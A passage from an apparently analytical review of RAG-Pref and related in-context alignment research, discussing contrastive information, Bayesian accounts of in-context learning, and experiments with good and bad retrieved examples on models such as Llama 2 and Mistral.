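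|---|---|---|
| Good-only retrieval | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| RAG-Pref with example A | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| RAG-Pref with example B | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| RAG-Pref, observer doesn't know which example | 0.4 | 0.97 |

The average entropy with a known example is $(1.00 + 0.88)/2 = 0.94$ bits. Learning which example RAG-Pref used reduces the observer's uncertainty from 0.97 to 0.94 bits, so the contrastive information is about 0.03 bits. This is positive, as Theorem 1 requires, but the share of good answers has fallen from 70% to 40%, and the model's entropy has risen from 0.88 bits under good-only retrieval to 0.94 bits.

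Lower entropy would not by itself have been a good sign either, because a model that always copied the dispreferred example would have zero entropy and give only bad answers.

Measuring RAG-Pref's divergence from good-only retrieval directly would not repair the argument. It would compare two systems that a developer could run, but it would still measure only the size of the change, and in this example the change is for the worse. The divergence averages 0.31 bits over A and B, ten times the contrastive information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows that replacing the true average with any other reference distribution gives an upper bound on mutual information. The excess is the divergence of the true average from the substitute, here 0.28 bits. Mutual information is therefore the difference between two divergences, an identity that Yang, Collins and colleagues (2017)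 call the golden formula in *Beta-Beta Bounds*.

The gap between a separate run and an average would disappear for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Such a reasoner makes the same prediction whether it predicts directly or first imagines further data and averages over the possibilities. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models have this property. They gave models such as Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4 a series of observations, for instance 50 flips of a biased coin, had the models generate more, and checked whether the predictions drifted on average.

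With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Deviations became more frequent with 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated in a task that described symptoms and diseases in words. These are simple artificial tasks, chosen because the correct Bayesian answer is known. RAG-Pref's case is harder because the bad examples come from a developer's store rather than the model's own expectations, and the instruction changes as well. There is little reason to expect a run with only good examples to match RAG-Pref's average.

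### The measured effect of dispreferred examples

Halloran also estimated contrastive information in experiments, using two sets of conversation requests, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and five versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3. One version had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The other four also had preference training, each by a different method.

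For each request, the model first wrote a response with RAG-Pref. Halloran then ran the same response through the model under three prompts: one without retrieved text, one with preferred examples, and one with both sets. Using the same text each time prevents differences in response length from affecting the comparison. At every token, the model assigns a probability to each entry in its vocabulary, so one can calculate the KL divergence between any two prompts and average it over the $T$ tokens of the response:

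$$D_w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, z^w, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

$$D_{wl} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, z^w, z^l, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

$D_w$ measures how far the preferred examples shift the model from its ordinary predictions, and $D_{wl}$ measures how far the preferred and dispreferred examples together shift it. The reported percentage of contrastive information is $(D_{wl} - D_w)/D_{wl}$.

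| Requests | SFT only | DPO | PPO | SimPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.20% | 0.68% | 0.19% |
| MT-Bench | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.33% | 0.10% |

All ten figures are positive, which Halloran takes as confirmation of Theorem 1, but they are tiny. Even where the figure was largest, preferred examples alone moved the model more than 99% as far from its ordinary predictions as preferred and dispreferred examples did together.

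The calculation doesn't estimate the mutual information in the theorem, though, because it uses the model without retrieved text as its reference. It also doesn't show how much RAG-Pref differs from good-only retrieval, because two sets of predictions can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other. Suppose a model without retrieved text gives a good answer with probability 0.5, good-only retrieval raises this to 0.7, and RAG-Pref lowers it to 0.3. Both methods diverge from the original model by 0.12 bits, so the reported percentage would be zero, even though RAG-Pref diverges from good-only retrieval by 0.49 bits and gives bad answers 70% of the time.

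Halloran also defines contrastive information in this experiment as the direct divergence between RAG-Pref and good-only retrieval, and notes that a KL divergence can't be negative. But the percentage comes from subtracting one divergence from another, which can give a negative result. If RAG-Pref lowered the probability in the last example from 0.7 to 0.6, its predictions would be closer to the original model's than good-only retrieval's are, and the percentage would be negative. The ten positive figures therefore show that RAG-Pref consistently moved the models slightly further from their ordinary predictions than good-only retrieval did. They don't test the theorem, which holds whatever the figures are.

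Halloran attributes the small effect to UltraFeedback, the source of the stored examples, in which preferred and dispreferred responses are semantically similar. This is plausible, since a slightly worse answer to an ordinary question may give the model little information that a good one doesn't. If this explanation is right, the percentage should be much larger for attacks on agents, where one response in each pair is a refusal and the other is a sequence of harmful tool calls. Halloran made the estimates only for the conversation requests, so the prediction remains untested for agent attacks, where the paper relies most on contrast to explain its results.

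For general conversation, the figures fit the proposed mechanism poorly, because RAG-Pref scored somewhat higher than good-only retrieval on the same benchmarks. If the bad examples hardly affect the model, contrast between good and bad is unlikely to explain much of that gain. Alternatively, a change at one important token, such as the first word of an answer, could redirect everything after it and still add little to an average over hundreds of tokens. Or the bad examples may have changed the direction of the shift more than its size.

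Calculating the divergence directly between RAG-Pref and good-only retrieval would help separate these explanations, and it needs only the probabilities Halloran already computed. A developer could also keep the same examples and swap their labels. If the answers barely changed, the model would be responding to the additional text rather than to the distinction between good and bad.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

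Even without a proof that dispreferred examples help, models could have a mechanism for learning from them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an influential account of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how it continues, such as the usual format of a short biography. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, it infers that names go with nationalities and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

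In mathematical terms, the model averages its predictions over all possible concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

Xie and colleagues assume that a hidden Markov model, a kind of random process, generates the documents, that the language model has learned their distribution perfectly, and that all the examples in a prompt share one concept from the training data. A string of separate examples doesn't look like an ordinary document, so each example must also provide enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural transitions between examples. Under these conditions, they prove that the model's predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows without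 limit.

RAG-Pref retrieves two or eight examples per side, far from that limit. In Xie and colleagues' simulations with small models, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, and in some settings a few examples gave worse results than none. The models also failed to learn from examples of concepts absent from their training data.

The theory contains no ranked or bad examples, so applying it to RAG-Pref requires extending it. Suppose the preferred example is a short, polite reply, which suits a user who wants brevity and a user who wants politeness equally well, and the dispreferred example is a long, polite reply. If the user who wants brevity is four times as likely as the other user to reject the long reply, a model that takes the label into account should raise the probability of "wants brevity" from 0.5 to 0.8. A model that overlooks the label will treat the long reply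 as another sample of what the user likes. If the user who wants politeness is four times as likely to like that reply, this model will lower the probability of "wants brevity" to 0.2.

The same example therefore improves or worsens the model's guess, depending on whether the model has learned what the label means. It may have learned this from style guides and lists of dos and don'ts, but the theory doesn't establish that it did. Falck and colleagues' results are another reason not to take the Bayesian account too literally.

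### Learning from ranked responses in context

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, study examples much closer to RAG-Pref's. Each consists of a query, a response and a reward that indicates how good the response is. The researchers ask whether a transformer, the design behind most large language models, could use such examples to improve its output without changing its weights.

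The model task is numerical. All the responses in a prompt are attempts at the same query, and the correct response is an unknown linear function of that query. The transformer never sees the correct response, so it has to work out a better response from attempts of varying quality and their rewards.

With one preferred response $y_w$ and one dispreferred response $y_l$, the update that Wang and colleagues derive moves the current prediction $\hat{y}$ as follows:

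$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = \hat{y} + 2\eta\,\beta_l\,(y_w - y_l), \qquad \beta_l = \frac{e^{-\lVert \hat{y}-y_l\rVert^2}}{e^{-\lVert \hat{y}-y_w\rVert^2} + e^{-\lVert \hat{y}-y_l\rVert^2}} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta_l$ is close to one when the current prediction is much nearer to the dispreferred response. Suppose the prediction is 0, the preferred response is 2, the dispreferred response is −1, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Then $\beta_l$ is about 0.95, and the prediction moves to 0.57. If the labels are swapped, the prediction is already nearer to the preferred response, so it moves by only about 0.03 in the opposite direction.

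This is one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model, on the kind of pairwise preference loss used in RLHF and DPO. The subtraction $y_w - y_l$ supplies the minus sign that a prompt seems to lack. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this step with attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of a prompt. One attention head picks out the response with the highest reward, and a second computes a weighted average of both responses. Their construction needs $N-1$ blocks of layers for a ranking of $N$ responses.

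The theory predicts improvement if the rewards are accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a 20-layer transformer on this task, and its errors fell as they added ranked responses to the prompt. The errors were much larger when they replaced some of the rewards with random numbers, and a five-layer model also did much worse.

However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on ordinary text produces them. The transformer in the experiments was trained on this very task. RAG-Pref also gives the model responses to several different questions, labelled in words rather than with numerical rewards. Even in the toy task, a lower preference loss may not mean a better answer. With a single pair, every step moves the prediction directly away from the dispreferred response, so repeated steps would carry it past the preferred one and onwards without limit. The model needs several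 ranked responses to locate the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried a related procedure on real language models. The model answers a request, judges its answer, and then answers again with the first answer and the judgement in its prompt. With Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, this reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 95% to 1%, and of another from 91% to 29%. So a model can benefit from a bad answer in its prompt, at least when the answer is to the same request and comes with a criticism. Most of the benefit may come from the criticism. In tests of social bias, written criticism helped considerably more than a numerical score, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to correct itself even when the criticism was accurate. RAG-Pref's template labels an example as dispreferred without giving the reason.

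Other researchers train models to learn from preferences in context. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) does this for decision-making tasks, using an objective derived in the same way as DPO's. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a transformer uses a series of one person's choices to predict which of two new responses that person would prefer. A fixed calculation first subtracts the numerical features of one response in each pair from those of the other, which cancels whatever the two have in common, and the transformer receives the result. RAG-Pref uses language models without this specialised training. It also searches for preferred and dispreferred responses separately, so it often has no matching pair to subtract.

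## Experiments that retrieve only good answers

RAG-Pref grew out of experiments that retrieved only good answers. Most of these experiments used untuned models, which have not been trained for conversation. Good examples greatly improved these models' answers, but most of the improvement did not depend on retrieval.

An example can help a model in at least three ways. It shows the format and style of a helpful answer, whatever its subject. If it resembles the user's request, it also shows how to handle that kind of request. And if a stronger model wrote it, the weaker model can imitate an answer better than its own. Only the second benefit requires retrieval, because a fixed prompt can provide the other two.

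### Han's experiment

Han used the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, without any chat training. The store held 9,716 prompts from Open Assistant, an open collection of conversations. GPT-3.5 wrote a new answer to each prompt, which made the style more consistent. For each request, a retrieval model called Contriever ranked the stored prompts by similarity. The program added the closest prompts and their answers until they filled about 3,000 tokens, skipping any pair longer than 500 tokens. It put the closest pair last, next to the user's request. On average, 9.4 pairs fit.

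The test had 300 requests, including creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended questions, and each model answered every request five times. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

| Model (13 billion parameters) | Examples in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untuned | None | 11.4% |
| Llama 2, untuned | 10.8 random | 62.9% |
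| Llama 2, untuned | 9.4 retrieved | 78.4% |
| Llama 1, untuned | 3.2 retrieved | 36.7% |
| Guanaco (Llama 1 after fine-tuning) | None | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | None | 84.1% |

Retrieved examples raised the win rate by 67 points. Random examples from the same store raised it by 51.5, so choosing similar ones added 15.5 points, a little under a quarter of the total gain.

Han points out that the untuned model with retrieved examples slightly outperformed Guanaco, which had been trained on about 9,000 examples. But Guanaco started from Llama 1, an older and weaker model. With retrieved examples, Llama 1 won only 36.7% of comparisons, less than half Guanaco's rate. Llama 1 could take in less text, so its prompt held only about three examples, and a longer prompt might have narrowed the gap.

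The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also gave mixed responses to the user who wanted a brutal roast. It politely declined in one attempt and wrote a paragraph of abuse in another, so using a much larger model didn't resolve the conflict between the retrieved examples. Han suggests that a larger store with finer distinctions might resolve it.

### Three fixed examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a system prompt and the same three examples for every request, a method they call URIAL. They wrote the answers by hand in the style of a commercial chatbot, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where suitable and a short summary. In one example, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to deal with the friend. The system prompt and examples total 1,011 tokens.

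They compared URIAL with retrieval from a store of 800,000 question-answer pairs. OpenAI models graded the answers to 1,000 requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, each from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with the first five scores averaged.

| Examples | Five quality aspects | Safety | All six aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
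| None | 3.16 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Fixed, in a plain style | 3.42 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Retrieved | 4.03 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL | 4.34 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| None (Llama 2 Chat) | 4.36 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

URIAL beat retrieval by about 0.6 points overall, but more than half of that lead came from safety. On the other five aspects, its lead was about 0.3. Every URIAL prompt included an example of how to handle a harmful request and a system prompt that asked for harmless answers. The retrieval prompt had no such system prompt, and its examples depended on the request.

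The system prompt explains little of URIAL's success. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested every combination of URIAL's layout, system prompt and examples on three sizes of Llama 2. The 7-billion-parameter model scored at least 4.19 whenever the prompt contained the examples, while the 70-billion-parameter model never exceeded 3.81 without them. With the examples alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.28. Adding the system prompt raised its safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.36 to 4.25.

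### How much is style

URIAL's examples differ from plain ones in content as well as style. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating style by having GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20 examples while preserving their meaning. The researchers put one example at a time into an untuned model's prompt and measured the change in its average score on the same six aspects. The original examples raised the score by 0.18 points. The examples raised it by 1.02 after GPT-4o made the answers longer, more conversational and divided into an introduction, points and a summary. The three-part structure alone gave the same 0.18 gain as the original examples, while the conversational tone alone gave a gain of 0.54.

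This is good evidence that style matters, but the rewriting also added detail, and GPT-4o is a much stronger writer than the model that read the examples. GPT-4o also graded the results, so it may have favoured its own style, and language model judges tend to favour long, polished answers. Safety examples gained much less from rewriting, with the best style raising their effect only from 0.74 to 0.80.

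To look for the effect of style in individual tokens, Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 Chat write answers and checked which token the untuned version would have chosen at each position. The untuned model's first choice matched the chat model's token in 77.7% of positions, and one of its top three matched in 92.2%. The largest differences were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were more common near the start of an answer. Because the untuned model was always given what the chat model had already written, the result shows that it can continue a good answer, but it may be unable to begin one.

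If starting a response is the main difficulty, a model should need the examples only briefly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* by removing the examples after the model had written ten tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 then won 42.1% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, compared with 42.5% when the examples stayed in the prompt throughout and 24.7% without examples.

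Their full method, PICA, also saves some of the model's internal activations while the examples are present and reinserts them afterwards. This raised the win rate to 45.9%, and the model generated text 5.45 times as fast as it did with the examples in place. PICA often did badly on requests for lists, such as a list of famous musicians. Liu and colleagues found that the examples influence the output again at the start of each list item, but PICA has removed them by then.

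The first ten tokens can also determine whether a response begins with "Here's how" or "I'm sorry, but I can't", so influencing only the opening can still change what the answer contains.

### Decoding settings and second turns

In Lin and colleagues' tests, URIAL scored higher than the official chat versions of Mistral-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues then tested URIAL more widely in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and a judge scores both answers from 1 to 10.

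| Model | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untuned, with URIAL | 6.84 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| GPT-4 before tuning, with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The gap is much wider on the second answer. URIAL's examples each contain one question and one answer, and the models seem to copy that format too closely. Adding more single-turn examples lowered the second score further, below the models' score with no examples. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each URIAL example, Llama-3.1-8B's second score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68.

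They also found that decoding settings, the rules for choosing a token from the model's probabilities, had a large effect. URIAL's settings always choose the highest-ranked token and penalise repetition. With these settings but no examples, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Much of an untuned model's poor performance can therefore come from random token choices, which do less damage after chat training. Han chose tokens with some randomness, so the 11.4% win rate without examples may understate Llama 2's ability. The comparison between random and retrieved examples is more reliable because both used the same settings.

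First-answer scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, while training on the same data kept improving the models up to 4,000 examples. On Mistral-7B, prompting matched training up to about 50 examples, and on Llama-3.1-8B, training took 2,000 or more examples to match the best prompt.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples or paired the answers with the wrong questions. This test is directly relevant to RAG-Pref, which gives the model stored responses without the requests they answered.

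| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions with their answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| The three answers alone | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Leaving out the questions barely lowered scores with three examples. With six, the drop was larger, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.98 with answers alone and 7.81 with complete pairs. RAG-Pref's experiments on general conversation put sixteen items in the prompt, so the missing questions might matter there.

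The last two rows show that style and relevance overlap. An answer to the wrong coding question did far less harm than an answer from another category, and it still looks like an answer about code. Retrieving poems for a user who wants a poem may help mainly by supplying the right style.

### What similarity to the request adds

Han's comparison of random and retrieved examples is a fairly clean test of relevance, since little differed besides how the examples were selected. Both sets came from the same store, with answers by the same model, and used the same template. The prompts with random examples even held slightly more of them.

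Lin and colleagues' retrieved examples also beat plain fixed ones, by 3.72 to 3.18, but that comparison is less well controlled because they had filled the retrieval store with longer answers. The model wrote about 157 words per answer with retrieved examples and 87 with the plain ones. On the same model, Hua and colleagues found almost no benefit from retrieval, with scores of 3.38 for retrieved examples and 3.31 for fixed ones. Their search covered only a few dozen candidates, so it must rarely have found a close match.

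Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, tested retrieval together with a way of choosing among several answers. The model writes three answers with good examples in its prompt. It then scores each answer $y$ by how much the examples $d$ raise its likelihood after request $x$:

$$S(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid d, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} .$$

Suppose the examples raise the likelihood of one answer from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of another from 0.001 to 0.01. The first answer is still more likely, but its likelihood only doubled, while the second's rose tenfold. Their scores are 0.69 and 2.30, so the system returns the second answer. DPO uses the same log-ratio to compare a model after training with the model before it. Here, the model with examples replaces the trained model, and no weights change.

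Song and colleagues put two examples in each prompt, chosen at random, with BM25, or with a two-stage method. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and here it searched the ends of the stored prompts. The two-stage method took BM25's top 20 results and reranked them using embeddings. A separate reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scored the final answers. Its scores have no natural unit. For comparison, answers from Llama 2 Chat, which had written the examples, scored 83.6, and the original answers in the HH-RLHF dataset scored −11.7.

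| Method | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −36.5 | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Random examples, one answer | 18.9 | 55.2 | 63.8 |
| Random examples, best-scoring of three answers | 25.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| BM25 examples, best of three | 44.1 | 65.8 | 73.1 |
| Two-stage examples, best of three | 50.2 | 68.3 | 70.9 |

For Llama 2, random examples added 86 points, choosing among three answers added 7, and two-stage retrieval added 6. Retrieval added about 25 points for the weaker LLaMA and 2 for Mistral, which did better with BM25 alone. Song and colleagues conclude that strong models can use examples well without a fine-grained search. When they used GPT-3.5's answers as examples instead, two-stage retrieval added 7 points for both Llama 2 and Mistral.

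A reward model can have the same biases as an LLM judge. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare 200 answers with the dataset's preferred ones, and its verdicts broadly agreed with the scores.

### Imitating better answers

Song and colleagues also varied the source of the answers in the examples. Llama 2 scored −16.1 with random examples from the original dataset, after choosing among three answers. When Llama 2 Chat rewrote the answers to those prompts, the score rose to 62.3. Better stored answers therefore raised this model's score more than ten times as much as retrieval did.

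With the original answers, retrieval lowered Llama 2's result from −10.5 to −15.9 in a version that also used rejected answers for scoring. Song and colleagues think the preferred and rejected answers were too similar in quality, and that finding closer examples made the confusion worse. A developer with mediocre data may gain more from rewriting it than from improving the search.

A stronger model doesn't always write better examples. GPT-3.5's own answers scored higher than Llama 2 Chat's (89.9), yet Llama 2 scored only 53.9 with GPT-3.5's examples, about 8 points less than with Llama 2 Chat's. The other two models also did better with Llama 2 Chat's examples. Perhaps a small model can more easily imitate a model of its own size, or the reward model may have scored Llama 2 Chat's style higher.

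Rewriting by Llama 2 Chat changes both the style and the substance of an answer, so this experiment can't distinguish imitating a better answer's substance from imitating its style. Huang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by keeping URIAL's three questions and replacing its handwritten answers with GPT-4's. The two smaller Llama 2 models always did better with the handwritten answers, while the largest did better with GPT-4's in almost every setting. Small models may benefit more from a simple, consistent pattern, and large ones may be better able to use a stronger answer. The two sets of answers still differ in both style and substance, and each set has only three.

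### Models already trained for chat

Almost all of these results come from untuned models. Chat training already teaches a model to answer questions in a helpful style, so the largest gain from examples should shrink or disappear in chat-trained models. This matters for RAG-Pref because Halloran tested both it and the good-only retrieval baseline mostly on chat-trained models.

Tests of tuned models on other tasks gave similar results. *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 26 models on multiple-choice questions about images. Examples helped instruction-tuned models very little and sometimes made them worse, and retrieved examples did about as well as random ones. However, multiple-choice answers leave little room for better style, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports small, inconsistent gains on very simple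 text instructions, where three examples improved 12 of 20 instruction-tuned models.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) concludes that worked examples help both tuned and untuned models with mathematics, but examples improved only five of its ten results for untuned models.

Chat-trained models can still learn from examples when a task is hard for them. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave such models eight solved logic problems. On problems of medium difficulty, the examples raised accuracy from 57.3% to 72.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.0% to 92.1% for the newer Qwen3.5-27B. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.1% for Qwen3.5-27B but fell slightly, from 87.3% to 85.9%, for Gemma-4-31B. These examples taught a method of reasoning, which a chat-trained model may lack even if its style is already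 good. By analogy, retrieval may help such a model most when the store contains a policy or procedure the model doesn't know.

The main experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how correct examples can mislead a model. They gave chat-trained models 32 labelled examples and asked whether short texts were positive or negative. They edited the examples to reverse their meaning, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film, and corrected the labels to match. With every example edited, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ordinary texts fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The accuracy of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", reduced accuracy much less, so the models were not simply losing track of the task.

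An embedding search would have trouble screening out such examples, because the edited texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals and would appear as near neighbours. The same could happen in a preference store with two requests that differ only in whether the user has permission, even though one should be answered and the other refused.

The position of the edited examples also mattered, at least for Llama 2, the oldest model. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 examples, its accuracy was 72.9% with the edited examples in random positions and 58.1% with them last. Llama-3.1-8B did not show this weakness. Han's system puts the closest match last, where a misleading example would have lowered Llama 2's accuracy the most.

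## Experiments that add bad answers to the good ones

A bad example is worth including in a prompt if it teaches the model something that another good example would not. Adding one also makes the prompt longer and gives the model more text on the subject, so an improvement doesn't show that the model used the contrast between good and bad. Experiments that separate these effects have given mixed results.

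### One of each against two good answers

Gao and Das made a fairly even comparison between a prompt with a good and a bad answer to the same question and a prompt with good answers to two different questions. They tested both on 500 questions from a cooking forum on StackExchange and 500 from NoStupidQuestions, a general forum on Reddit. In a separate task, the model had to write a sentence containing five given words, and the bad example was one of its own failed attempts. They picked the examples at random after finding that searching for similar ones made little difference.

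In the basic version, the prompt only labelled the answers as preferred and less preferred. In a longer version, the model first described what distinguished the two answers, then wrote its own using both the examples and the description. Another version kept the description but dropped the examples. The table gives the results for GPT-4, using the top-voted and bottom-voted answers as the forum examples.

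| Prompt | StackExchange score | Reddit score | Sentences with all five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.575 | 0.580 | 85.0% |
| Two good answers | 0.582 | 0.590 | 90.0% |
| One good, one bad | 0.595 | 0.660 | 92.3% |
| Description only | 0.590 | 0.661 | 90.3% |
| One good, one bad and description | 0.610 | 0.665 | 94.3% |

Replacing the second good answer with a bad one helped in all three tasks, and also helped GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the forum scores come from a GPT-4 judge whose own prompt included good and bad answers, so it may have rewarded the same features that the contrast brought out. On Reddit, Gao and Das also used a scoring model trained on real votes, which showed almost no gain for GPT-4. Its answers scored 0.657 with no examples, 0.656 with two good examples, 0.658 with one good and one bad, and 0.660 with the description added.

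The word task needs no judge, so its gain of 2.3 points is better evidence. The further gain from the description is harder to interpret, because the model could also reason before answering. A prompt with two good answers and a request to describe what they had in common would have been a fairer comparison.

Gao and Das also had ChatGPT write cooking answers in contrasting styles, such as concise and detailed. They measured how similar each model's output was to a reference answer in the desired style. GPT-4's similarity score rose from 0.809 with two good examples to 0.828 with one of each, and adding the description raised it to 0.875. GPT-3's score fell from 0.886 to 0.817, below its 0.849 with no examples, and adding the description raised it only to 0.869. GPT-3 may have partly copied the style it was supposed to avoid.

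A model's own unaided answer worked about as well as a downvoted human one when used as the bad example. Gao and Das suggest that people often downvote replies for rudeness or self-promotion, faults that chat models rarely have. The model's own answer shows the model its actual faults, such as a flat, impersonal tone.

### Winning and losing answers for simulated users

The strongest contrary result comes from Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, who tested whether a model could adapt to one person's taste. They simulated each user by combining ten existing reward models in different proportions. User $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score

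$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i\,\text{RM}_b(x,y),$$

where $\text{RM}_b$ is the score from reward model $b$ and $w_b^i$ is the weight that the user places on it. Two users with different weights can rank the same answers differently.

The researchers collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts from strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They then assigned each of 1,000 simulated users one new request, found five similar prompts and took the answers to each that scored highest and lowest under that user's scoring formula. Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied to the request with one, three or five of these examples in its prompt, and the researchers scored the reply with the same formula. When Llama's prompt contained both kinds of answer, it ended with an instruction to resemble the winning ones and differ from the losing ones, similar to the instruction in RAG-Pref.

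Zollo and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the examples: winning and losing answers together, winning answers only, losing answers only, and losing answers mislabelled as winning. Winning answers alone gave the best results. The combined prompt did worse even though it contained twice as many answers.

However, losing answers helped more when the prompt labelled them correctly than when it labelled them as winning. The answers were the same in both cases, so the model must have used the labels. It could apparently learn something from being told what a user disliked, but it learned more from good answers alone.

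Even the mislabelled answers worked better than no examples. Zollo and colleagues attribute this to the eight models that wrote the answers, all of which were stronger than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A user's least favourite answer was therefore often better than what the small model would have written, and telling the model to avoid it could steer it away from good features as well as bad ones. This makes the experiment a hard test of whether bad examples help. Its results are more relevant to general conversation than to agent safety, where the dispreferred response may be a completed attack with nothing worth copying.

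In conversation data, it may not be clear what is wrong with the rejected answer. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, asked language models to describe a user who would prefer each answer in a pair, including the rejected one. In one pair, about taking brownies to a cake sale, the chosen answer was direct, while the rejected one also covered packaging, which a practical baker might want. GPT-4o judged 91% of the best open model's descriptions accurate. Three doctoral students found the users who would prefer rejected answers plausible, but thought they were less common than those who would prefer the chosen ones.

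A capable model can therefore find a reason to prefer either response in a pair. This ability should help it understand a correctly labelled pair, but could also lead it to justify a wrong label convincingly.

### Bad answers as search terms

A retrieval system can use bad answers without putting them in the prompt. In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues gave each new user a short history of random questions, possibly unrelated to the current request. They looked for similar users among 10,000 others and borrowed examples from them. The best representation of a user's taste was the average difference between the embeddings of their winning and losing answers. The prompt contained only winning answers. Borrowing examples this way worked slightly better than using the new user's own history.

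Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, used mistakes to find better correct examples. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer half the questions in each of seven reasoning datasets and sorted its solutions into a correct and an incorrect store. For a new question, their program retrieves a similar correct solution and a similar incorrect one. It then searches the correct store for the solution closest to the incorrect one and puts both correct solutions in the prompt. This is meant to show the model correct solutions to the kind of problem it tends to get wrong.

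One of the paper's baselines put the incorrect solution itself in the prompt, with an instruction to learn from the correct solution and avoid the mistakes in the incorrect one. The table shows accuracy on three of the datasets and the average over all seven. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA contains questions that require common sense. In the third, the model must join the last letters of several words.

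| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Last letters | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 66.1% | 41.8% | 74.4% |
| Two similar correct | 73.1% | 63.1% | 67.7% | 76.6% |
| One similar correct, one similar incorrect | 71.7% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 75.1% |
| Two random correct | 77.7% | 65.8% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| One similar correct, one found through a mistake | 78.6% | 66.0% | 76.5% | 80.3% |

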